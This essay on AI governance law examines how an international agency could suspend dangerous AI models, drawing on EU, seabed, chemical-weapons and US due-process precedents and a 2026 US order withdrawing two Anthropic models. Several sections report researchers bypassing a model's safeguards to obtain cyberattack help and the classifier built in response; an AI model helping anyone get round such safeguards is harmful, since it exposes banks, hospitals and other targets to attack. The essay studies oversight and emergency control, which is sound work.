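Three weeks passed between the board's decision and the deadline for the ban to take effect. At that pace, the 30-day order in the example would reach the developer with nine days left. A treaty could shorten the steps to hours, as EU banking law does for failing banks, but the national regulator would then have no time to examine the evidence and could do little more than forward the order.

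Norwegian users had some protection while the board deliberated, because their regulator had already acted. An AI treaty could copy this by letting the first regulator to discover a danger suspend the model for users in its own country, while the agency decided whether to extend the suspension to every member. A mistaken order would do less harm because it would begin in one market. But, like the national kill switch discussed in Barbados, a suspension in one country would not stop attackers who used the model from another.

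Meta also found a way to keep its advertising business going. According to National Law Review's *Irish DPA to Ban Meta from Processing Personal Data for Behavioral Advertising* (2023), the company announced an ad-free paid subscription before the board published its decision. Users could pay from €9.99 a month or consent to behavioural advertising. The ban covered only the two legal grounds Meta had used before, so the company could now rely on consent and keep showing most people the same kind of advertisement. The Irish regulator was still examining whether the new arrangement was lawful.

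Similarly, if the order named version 4.1 of an AI model, the developer could retrain it slightly and release version 4.2 the next day. The agency could instead ban any model that gives a certain kind of help with cyberattacks, but the developer would then find it harder to know what it was allowed to sell. A better rule might name the version and forbid the developer from releasing a close successor until the agency had tested it.

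The remaining weakness is that a regulator may refuse to act or miss its deadline. In the EU, the Commission could take the regulator's country to the Court of Justice, which usually takes more than a year to decide such a case. Ireland's two-week deadline worked because the Irish regulator chose to obey a decision it disliked. A global agency's members would have less practice in obeying one another's decisions and, in most cases, no common court to enforce them. The division of responsibility also makes it unclear whom the company should sue.

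### When the order binds only the state

Under most treaties, including MIRI's draft, the state promises to restrain its own companies and chooses how to do so. A government may want to keep a treaty promise but lack the legal power to do so, as happened in *Medellín v. Texas*.

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for his part in two murders. A treaty required the police to tell him after his arrest that he could contact the Mexican consulate, but they did not. Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of Medellín and about fifty other Mexicans to see whether this failure had harmed them. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal by six votes to three, as Oxford University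 Press's *Medellín v. Texas* recounts.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a ruling of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) bound the United States under international law, but held that it did not bind American courts. A treaty has force in those courts only if Congress passes a law to implement it or the treaty is "self-executing", meaning that its text shows that the President and Senate intended it to apply without further legislation. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ rulings in its own cases. The majority read this as a promise that the government would act later.

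The Charter's remedy for disobedience supported that reading. The Congressional Research Service explains that if the losing state does not comply, the winning state can take the matter to the UN Security Council, which may decide what to do. The United States has a veto there. The majority reasoned that the Senate would not have kept this political means of avoiding compliance if it had expected any American judge to enforce the ICJ's rulings automatically.

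President Bush's support made no difference because, the court held, a president cannot turn an international duty into domestic law without Congress. In July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures necessary to prevent Medellín's execution while it considered a new request from Mexico. Members of Congress introduced a bill that would have given the prisoners a hearing, but it did not pass. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August, less than three weeks after the ICJ's order.

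In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the majority had looked for wording that treaty drafters would rarely think to include. Treaties take effect in the courts at once in some countries and only after legislation in others, so a text that many countries negotiate will usually leave the question to each of them. He feared that the ruling would put many older treaties in doubt. His argument is a good one for treaties already in force, but the drafters of a new AI treaty know what wording American courts look for and can include it.

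The AI agency in the example would be in a weaker position than the ICJ, which had given a final judgment after hearing both governments. The agency would have issued an interim measure before hearing the company. Even if the President wanted to enforce the suspension, the developer could ask a federal court which Act of Congress authorised it. The government might rely on an existing power such as export controls, but these concern foreign access to American technology, and a judge might doubt that they cover a service sold only to Americans.

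An agreement that is not a treaty would give a court even less to enforce. *International AI Institutions* points to a trend in US policy away from treaties and towards non-binding international agreements. A president can make such an agreement quickly and without the Senate, so it may be the most likely form for a first deal on AI. Under such a deal, an American developer could choose whether to obey an order to stop, unless domestic law already gave the government the power to compel it.

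### Emergency orders on the deep seabed

Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority in *Medellín*, contrasted the Charter with a much more strongly worded treaty. The United Nations' *Statute of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* requires member states to enforce decisions of the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber "in the same manner as judgments or orders of the highest court" in their own countries. The chamber is part of the regime that governs mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. That regime is also the clearest case of states giving an international body an emergency power to stop a company's work.

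The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, has more than 170 members and controls mining in that area. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), its 36-member Council can issue emergency orders that suspend or change a company's work if mining threatens to damage the ocean seriously. The procedure for companies exploring for polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in metals such as nickel and cobalt, appears in regulations of the International Seabed Authority:

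1. A company must promptly report any incident that has caused or threatens serious harm.
2. The Secretary-General notifies the company, the state that sponsors it and all the Authority's members. The Secretary-General must also take whatever temporary measures are practical and reasonable. These last until the Council decides what to do, or for 90 days at most.
3. An expert commission studies the evidence, including what the company has already done, and recommends further measures.
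4. The Council considers the recommendation and any information from the company, and may then order a suspension.
5. If the company does not promptly comply, the Council takes the necessary practical measures itself or arranges for others to take them.

Before a company tests its mining equipment, it must guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to obey an emergency order, or that the Council can act in its place. This avoids the difficulty the Commission faces when a company defies it. An AI agency could similarly require a developer to show, before a large training run, that it could shut the run down within an hour and that someone else could do so if the developer refused.

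These orders bind a mining company because it agreed, when it applied, to "accept as enforceable" the decisions of the Authority's organs. It must make this promise in writing, and a member state must sponsor its application. The company therefore cannot object that it never agreed to obey an international body, and a court does not have to decide whether the treaty has direct effect. An AI treaty could copy this by requiring every developer to sign a contract with the agency before buying a large number of AI chips. The developer's consent would be somewhat artificial, since it could not compete without the chips, but mining companies are in a similar position because the treaty's members recognize no other lawful way to obtain nodules from the international seabed.

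Sovereignty is a much smaller problem for seabed mining than it would be for AI. No state may claim any part of the international seabed, so an order to stop mining there does not override a government on its own territory. AI data centres are on national territory, connect to national power grids and serve domestic customers. The seabed rules show that states will let an international body stop a company in an emergency, but they are weaker evidence that states would allow this within their own territory.

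Even on the seabed, powerful states kept some control. Under the 1982 convention, an emergency order could last at most 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. Industrialised countries disliked other parts of the deal, and negotiators rewrote much of it in the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), which prevails where the two conflict. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement gave U.S. Permanent seat in Council of international seabed authority* describes how the agreement replaced the Council's voting rules, including the 30-day limit, with "chambered voting". Without consensus, a decision of substance now needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. One chamber consists of the four states that have invested most in seabed mining, so three of them can stop an emergency order. A similar rule for AI would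 let the countries with the largest developers protect them, although no country could do so alone.

The best-known use of the temporary power was against a protest. In late 2023 Greenpeace activists disrupted a ship working for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a company with an exploration contract in the Pacific, and the Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority responded with immediate measures. According to the Authority's *SG Report to the Council on the Immediate Measures* (2024), the protest had prevented NORI from measuring the after-effects of an earlier mining test. Greenpeace had signed no contract with the Authority, so it is hard to see how the measures could bind it. An AI agency that relied on contracts would have the same difficulty with anyone who ran a model without signing a contract, such as a group that had downloaded or stolen the model.

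### A company that turns to another country

A larger gap in the seabed regime opened in 2025, when the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, NORI's Canadian parent, applied to mine the international seabed under American law. The United States has never joined the convention. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), Secretary-General Leticia Carvalho warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law, but the Authority cannot cancel a US permit. In July 2025 the Authority's Council began an inquiry into possible non-compliance, as RNZ's *International Seabed Authority launches inquiry into deep sea mining firm* (2025) reported.

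The Authority has contracts with NORI and another company in the group, Tonga Offshore Mining, but not with the US subsidiary. It can therefore put pressure on the group only through the companies that signed. In March 2026 its members still had not agreed what statements about liability to require from parent companies. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness by training a model through a new subsidiary in a country outside the treaty. A contract that also bound the parent company and every business it controls would remedy this, because the group could lose its chips or its access to members' markets if any of them breached it.

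NORI tested whether a company can in turn hold the international body to its rules by asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry. It argued that the Authority had not explained the procedure or the basis of its questions. The chamber ruled 43 days after receiving the case. In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), it let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to observe due process, explain its questions and give NORI a reasonable time to answer.

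The convention bars the chamber from replacing the Authority's judgement with its own. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads the ruling as confirming that judges may still check whether the procedure was fair. If the Council ordered NORI to stop work, the chamber could therefore ask whether the Council had followed its rules and stayed within its powers, but not whether a milder measure would have been wiser.

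The strong enforcement clause requires national courts to enforce the chamber's decisions, but it does not cover emergency orders, which come from the Council. If a company ignored an emergency order and the Council could not stop the work itself, the Authority would have to sue before the chamber and take the resulting decision to a national court. Even if the chamber acted as quickly as it did for NORI, a 30-day suspension would end before a national judge saw the case. An AI treaty could extend the clause to the agency's own orders, but national courts would then have to enforce an order based on a regulator's first look at the evidence as if it were a judgment of their highest court.

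### Inspections that only a large majority can stop

States have accepted intrusion on their own territory under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country, public or private. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can cancel the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 votes, but only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

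The inspection therefore goes ahead unless the Council stops it. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, any member of its council can block an inspection. If the AI agency in the example followed the chemical weapons rule, its suspension order would stand unless three-quarters of the council voted against it within 12 hours. A powerful state could not by itself protect its own developer, but a large majority could quickly correct an obvious mistake. Council members would find it hard to judge technical evidence in that time. Many would probably abstain, which would help keep the order in force.

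The rules for carrying out an inspection also give the inspected state some protection. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and it can take up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them into the site. It can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors may enter, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer their suspicions in other ways.

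The United States uses this time to involve a judge. Under the 1998 law implementing the convention, a company can refuse a challenge inspection, and the government must then obtain a criminal search warrant. This requires probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe that a crime has taken place. The law also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. Either a judge or the President can therefore cause the United States to miss the convention's strict deadlines.

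A similar arrangement could work for AI. An American judge could check within a day or two whether the agency had reproduced its test results on the version of the model being sold. This would put a national court between the agency and the company without requiring the court to decide whether the model was too dangerous. However, other countries might add their own conditions, and some of their courts might be slower or more open to political pressure.

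No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments that suspected one another of cheating used other means, partly because an inspection that found no violation would embarrass the accuser. The convention's members therefore agreed to the power but never experienced its full effect. An AI agency that regularly issued suspension orders would test their tolerance much more.

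### Health emergencies

Governments have been far more cautious about public health, even after Covid-19. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency even if the country where the outbreak began objects. The declaration comes with temporary recommendations on matters such as travel, but governments are free to ignore them, and they expire after three months unless renewed.

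The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, states that it gives the WHO Secretariat, including the Director-General, no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. It also says they cannot require a country to impose lockdowns or vaccination, or to ban travellers. The negotiators included this text because opponents in several countries had claimed that the agreement would let the WHO do these things.

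Two months later the United States rejected a separate set of changes to the health regulations, which WHO members had adopted in 2024. The changes created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its response. The Director-General's advice remained non-binding, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that countries that accepted the changes would be handing power to an organisation that could order lockdowns. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also objected that the wording was vague and broad. Members had until 19 July 2025 to opt out. The United States did so on 18 July, so the changes did not apply to it when they took effect for most other countries that September.

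Kennedy misdescribed the legal text, but the episode is still a warning for anyone drafting an AI treaty. A government that will not accept an organisation's non-binding advice on epidemics is unlikely to accept binding orders against some of its most valuable companies. Although the critics exaggerated, their concern was reasonable, because a recommendation made during an emergency can be hard to refuse. An AI agency that could only recommend a suspension might still move a company's share price within minutes, and the company would have no order to challenge.

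A lockdown during an epidemic restricts the daily lives of millions of people, whereas an AI suspension order restricts one company directly and its customers indirectly. Voters might therefore object less to a suspension order, but the company could lobby against it much more effectively than people under a lockdown could.

### Speed against national control

| How the order binds | How soon the company must stop | Where it can fail | What the state still controls |
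|---|---|---|---|
| Names the company, as EU decisions do | The same day | The company has nothing in a member state, or officials will not enforce the order | Physical enforcement |
| Names a national regulator, as with Meta | About three weeks | The regulator refuses, or the company changes its practice to avoid the ban | The wording of the ban, and any earlier ban at home |
| Names the state, as in *Medellín* | No fixed time | The government has no domestic power to act | The decision whether to comply |
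| Relies on a contract, as on the seabed | As soon as the Secretary-General acts | The parent company works through a subsidiary that did not sign | The decision to sponsor the company |

An order that names the company is the only one of these that fits the 30-day example without changes, but it leaves the state the least control and requires the biggest change from countries that have never belonged to anything like the EU. An order that names only the state is the easiest for governments to accept, and for that reason it gives the other members the least assurance that a dangerous model will be stopped.

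A treaty could combine the methods. The agency could send its order to the developer and the national regulator at the same time, and give the regulator 24 hours to adopt it or to refuse with published reasons. If the regulator did neither, the order would bind the developer directly. A government could then no longer protect the company by delaying and would have to refuse publicly. The other members could respond at once, for example by closing their own markets to the model. A determined government could still keep a dangerous model running.

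The automatic step would probably not work in the United States, because an order that took effect without an American official's decision would face the constitutional objections to foreign regulators. Congress could instead require the Secretary of Commerce to decide within the same 24 hours. If the secretary missed the deadline, a federal court could order the secretary to decide, but not to approve the suspension.

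## Acting first and hearing the company afterwards

When an order takes effect the same day, the developer will usually receive it before getting a proper hearing. Courts accepted this for urgent dangers long before AI. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Chicago's health inspectors could seize and destroy food they judged unfit to eat without first hearing the company that held it. The case concerned 47 barrels of poultry in cold storage, and the company could sue the inspectors afterwards if they were wrong. A suspended AI model can be restored, unlike destroyed food, but the agency would still have to explain why the hearing could not come first and how soon it would follow.

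### Eldridge's benefits and a halted model

American judges decide such questions with a test that Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out for the Supreme Court. Eldridge, a disabled worker, had answered a questionnaire about his health in 1972, and a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. It sent him its reasons and he disputed them in writing, but the government stopped his benefits. He argued that it owed him a hearing with evidence before the payments ended. The Court disagreed and told judges to weigh three factors:

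- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Some of the reasons Eldridge lost would not help an AI agency. The government would have repaid him in full if he had eventually won, whereas a developer that wins after 30 days cannot recover customers who have left. His case also depended on doctors' reports, which the Court considered reliable enough to judge on paper. Above all, before the payments stopped, the rules entitled him to a summary of the evidence, access to his file and a chance to submit more evidence. The case therefore supports replacing a full hearing with a short written exchange, but it is much weaker authority for having no exchange at all.

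In the 30-day example, the private interest depends on the company's size. A large developer would lose a month's sales of one product. A small company with a single model might go bankrupt before its hearing, which would put it closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Court required a full hearing in advance for those recipients because they might have nothing to live on while they waited.

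The risk of a mistake varies with the question. The developer could say within an hour whether the evaluators tested the version on sale, because checking only requires comparing two files. Asking would take the agency almost no effort and could prevent the error entirely. But experts might argue for months about how much the model would help a real attacker, and a rushed hearing would not settle that.

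The public interest in acting first is greatest when somebody is already using the model to attack a bank or a hospital, because every hour matters. If only the evaluators know about the weakness, waiting another day adds little danger. In most cases, therefore, the *Mathews* test would favour a brief exchange with the company before the agency acts, covering what the evaluators tested and whether others can reproduce the results, and a full hearing afterwards. An agency could skip the exchange during a live attack.

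### Coal mines and a suspended banker

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court considered a power much like a suspension order. A 1977 law required federal inspectors to close a surface coal mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public or threatened significant environmental harm. Coal operators in Virginia persuaded a trial court that the criteria were too vague and the wait for relief too long. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that protecting public health and safety can justify closing a mine before a hearing, provided the operator gets a prompt one afterwards. The operators had cited closures that officials later overturned, but the Court took these as evidence that the review procedure worked.

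The statute, as published by GovInfo, requires the Secretary of the Interior to decide within five days whether to grant temporary relief from an immediate closure. Environmental Law Reporter's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985) summarises a federal court ruling that, once the Secretary had missed this deadline, further pursuit of the department's own remedies was futile, which means a company in that position need not wait for the late decision.

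An AI treaty could adopt the five-day rule almost unchanged. The developer in the example would then know by the sixth day whether it could switch the model back on, and would lose at most a sixth of the month to a plainly mistaken order. The comparison with mining is less helpful on evidence. A mine inspector can often see the danger, such as a pile of waste about to slide onto a road, and the operator can show a second inspector the same pile. AI evaluators must infer danger from test results, so the agency would need to record its tests well enough for others to repeat them.

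*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) allowed a much longer wait. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, suspended James Mallen, the president of a small bank in Iowa, after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a wait of up to 90 days was acceptable in his circumstances.

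A regulator defending a slow procedure would cite this case, but the ruling depended heavily on an independent grand jury having already found probable cause that Mallen had committed a crime, which made an unjustified suspension less likely. In the AI example, the evaluators work for the agency that issues the order. If a laboratory outside the agency confirmed the result first, that would provide a similar safeguard and justify a somewhat later hearing. A ninety-day wait would still make the process useless to the developer, because its suspension would have ended two months earlier.

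### Surprise and urgency in EU law

EU law has a stronger presumption in favour of hearing people first. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. It also gives them access to their file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets, and obliges the institution to give reasons. The EU can limit these rights only by law, and only so far as is proportionate.

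The best-known exception comes from a case about the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group (C-27/09 P). The EU put the group on its list of terrorist organisations in 2002 and froze its funds. In July 2008 the Council relied on new information from France to keep the group on the list, without first showing it that information. The General Court annulled that decision, and in December 2011 the Court of Justice dismissed France's appeal.

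The Court of Justice explained that a first freeze must come as a surprise, since a group with a day's warning could move its money. The Council may therefore freeze funds without warning if it gives its reasons at the same time or immediately afterwards. Surprise serves no purpose once the funds are frozen, so before renewing the measure, the Council must disclose the new evidence against the group and let it respond.

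The need for surprise would seldom justify suspending an AI model before hearing the company. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can't hide it abroad overnight, and it has good reasons not to publish the model out of spite. A public warning could send attackers rushing to use the model, but the agency could warn the company privately. The agency would usually have to justify acting first on grounds of urgency, which is harder to claim once it has known about the problem for a week.

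The distinction between a first measure and a renewal would be useful for AI. An agency could impose a measure for 30 days without a hearing but would have to hear the developer before renewing it for another 30. The European Commission's interim orders need no end date, so the Commission might never have to renew one and trigger this duty. The developer would then depend on the weaker promise of a hearing "as soon as possible".

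### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government used a national power to effectively suspend two AI models worldwide, with very little procedure. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and met no objection.

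On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called the government that evening or the next morning. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

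The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. In the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model. The requirement applied immediately and "until further notice", and it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

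Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that the recall affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order's effect was broader than its text, but officials can hardly have been surprised, since they had asked for a complete withdrawal that afternoon.

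#### An unpublished legal basis

The Commerce Department did not publish the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted soon afterwards. The department often issues such orders in private letters, mostly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These letters take effect at once and let the department avoid the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The text of Lutnick's letter did not become public until 16 June, when Bloomberg published it.

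He had cited two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it odd that the department had used a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign national.

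A more basic question was whether anyone had exported anything. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training their own model on the answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, judged the legal framework plausible on its face in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), but noted that a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

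#### Two accounts of the danger

By the evening of the order, the government had given Anthropic only oral evidence, but the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the action. The report's researchers had asked Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that other public models could find them too. It added that perfect safeguards are probably impossible, so recalling every model with a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

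The government described a more serious threat. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the export order was a reluctant last resort. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. Other officials complained about the company's attitude. They told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity (*They screwed us*, 2026), although that order created only a voluntary arrangement.

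The later technical evidence favours Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. The government has not published an assessment that contradicts these results. These results do not rule out the other concern, about Chinese access, because the wrong people can obtain a model even if its safeguards work.

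A comparison with another model would have taken perhaps a few hours. Under the *Mathews* test, it would have been an extra safeguard that imposed little burden and had a high chance of exposing a mistake. The government would have had a stronger case for acting first if Amazon's researchers had produced something that no other public model could.

#### Restoration in stages

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had found that appropriate safeguards were in place. He let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Fable remained under the original restriction. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

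In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If they did find the old safeguards that strong, testing them on 12 June might have changed the decision.

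Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, share information about misuse and provide computing power for government testing. Some of this continued existing work, and some of it may improve safety. But it made these promises around the time its leading products were being kept off the market by an order that no court had reviewed. A developer in that position has a strong reason to settle rather than spend months proving that the order was unlawful.

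The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The controls ended a week later. Due process rules usually focus on an order's recipient, but this order may have hurt Legion more, relative to its size, than it hurt Anthropic, which received it.

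The government kept using informal pressure. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In August, the administration finalised a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). Developers therefore still could not read the rules that might block their next release.

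### What a hearing could have corrected

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to officials on Friday afternoon, before the letter came, that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same. Officials could reasonably say that they had heard the company. But due process requires a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", in the words of *Mathews*, and Anthropic was responding to an accusation that nobody had put in writing.

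Two months later, a court applied the *Mathews* test to another dispute between Anthropic and the US government. In February and March, the Defense Department had declared the company a risk to its supply chain after it refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, among other rights (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

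The entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three challenged decisions. Its main argument was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic could not access its models once the department had installed them, and the department tested each new model before using it. The government no longer disputed this in court. Lin found that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had raised their concern with it first. The evaluators who tested the wrong version in the 30-day example made the same kind of mistake.

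Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, such as when suspected terrorists might move their money. Without an emergency, the government must notify the organisation, disclose the unclassified material and let it reply at least in writing. Nine days earlier, the federal appeals court in Washington had required the same for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Lin's ruling did not settle all of Anthropic's disputes over its own label. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a narrower case was still pending in the appeals court.

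The government would have a better defence of the June order. It was responding to a specific technical report about a model that had been public for three days, and judges often defer to officials on national security. But officials had heard from Amazon the evening before they sent the letter. They could have sent Anthropic a written account of the problem on Friday morning and still acted that afternoon, with little delay. Urgency therefore explains why there was no full hearing, but it doesn't explain why the government gave no written reasons.

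| Protection | The June order | Would an international agency find it easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A 90-minute deadline by telephone, then a letter with immediate effect | No, because it would have more governments to inform |
| Public legal basis | None until the press published the letter | Yes, since its treaty would be public |
| Written reasons | Legal provisions without the facts | Yes, except when the facts come from secret intelligence |
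| Outside test before the order | None reported | Yes, if it had its own laboratories or could call on several countries' |
| Hearing on the evidence | Informal conversations | Yes, if the treaty required one |
| End date | "Until further notice" | Yes, if the treaty set one |

An agency could improve on the June order simply because its founders would have to write down its powers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the failure to the lack of a trusted process for testing one company's claims about another. It proposes a US agency with its own emergency powers, protection against capture by industry, and eventually mutual recognition of findings with allies. States could build an international body on the same plan. Such a body would be less likely to act on a quarrel between one administration and one company, although some members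 would bring their own quarrels.

An international agency could also protect companies that national constitutions leave out. Lin observed that some foreign targets have no due process rights under American law. A treaty could give a Chinese developer and an American one the same hearing, and each government would have a reason to agree, because its own companies would benefit abroad. The disadvantage is that a company facing the agency might have only the treaty, with no constitution to supply a right that the negotiators forgot. Anthropic, by contrast, could rely on the Fifth Amendment against the Pentagon even though the statute in that case did not guarantee it a prior hearing.

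Governments whose citizens lost access to Fable had no part in the American decision. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argued against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally, but users in Berlin still lost the service because of a letter their government had neither seen nor approved. In an international agency, Germany could at least ask for the evidence. But Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating with a single government. If the agency needed a vote to lift an order, a member with a rival developer might hold out for concessions, and the company could wait longer even when every member knew the order should be lifted.

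### Secret evidence and evidence held by the company

The agency has good reason to keep the details of a working bypass from the public, because attackers could use them. That reason is much weaker for the developer, which already has the model and needs to know how the bypass works to block it. The agency could send the technical details to a few named engineers within the hour and publish a general account later. In the Pentagon case, the government argued that the statute allowed it to limit disclosure, then filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

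Intelligence about people is harder to share. Suppose an agency knew from an informant that a foreign military had obtained a model. Even a summary given to the developer might reveal the informant, and an employee might pass it on. The United Kingdom has used special advocates in some security cases since 1997. These lawyers can read and challenge the secret evidence, but normally cannot discuss it with the person they are helping. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted this method for terrorism suspects only where they knew enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

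For an AI case, the advocate would need a technical expert with the same access. The developer would also need to learn the essentials, such as the dates, the model version and what the user had managed to do. An agency could promise not to suspend a model on intelligence alone unless it could disclose that much. This would leave national governments to deal with some real dangers, but it would make it harder for a member to use a secret claim against a competitor.

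International membership adds another difficulty, because the state that supplies the intelligence may forbid the agency to pass it on. In the People's Mojahedin litigation, France refused to let even the General Court see part of the material behind the listing. A member's intelligence service might give an AI agency its conclusion without the evidence. The agency would then be asking a company, and perhaps a judge, to trust a conclusion that the agency itself could not check.

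More often, the company will know more than the agency. It holds the model, its test records and the logs of users' requests. In the Pentagon case, Lin relied on statements by Anthropic's chief science officer and another executive about what the company could do to its models, because the government offered nothing to contradict them. A regulator without its own technical evidence can lose in the same way even when its suspicion is correct. It may also be tempted to treat the company's silence as proof of danger, which would punish a developer that needed a few days to find out what had happened.

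The June order depended on outside companies as well. Amazon supplied the report and had its own commercial interests, and Anthropic supplied most of the rebuttal. Their involvement doesn't make the evidence false, but an agency should not have to choose which company to believe. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right of access to the evidence that a stop must rest on. An agency with that right could run Amazon's test on Fable and on two or three rival models before deciding.

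A common scale would make the result easier to argue about. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could find it. The bypass in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. An agency could reasonably adopt these measures, but it should decide for itself what score justifies a suspension, because the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it.

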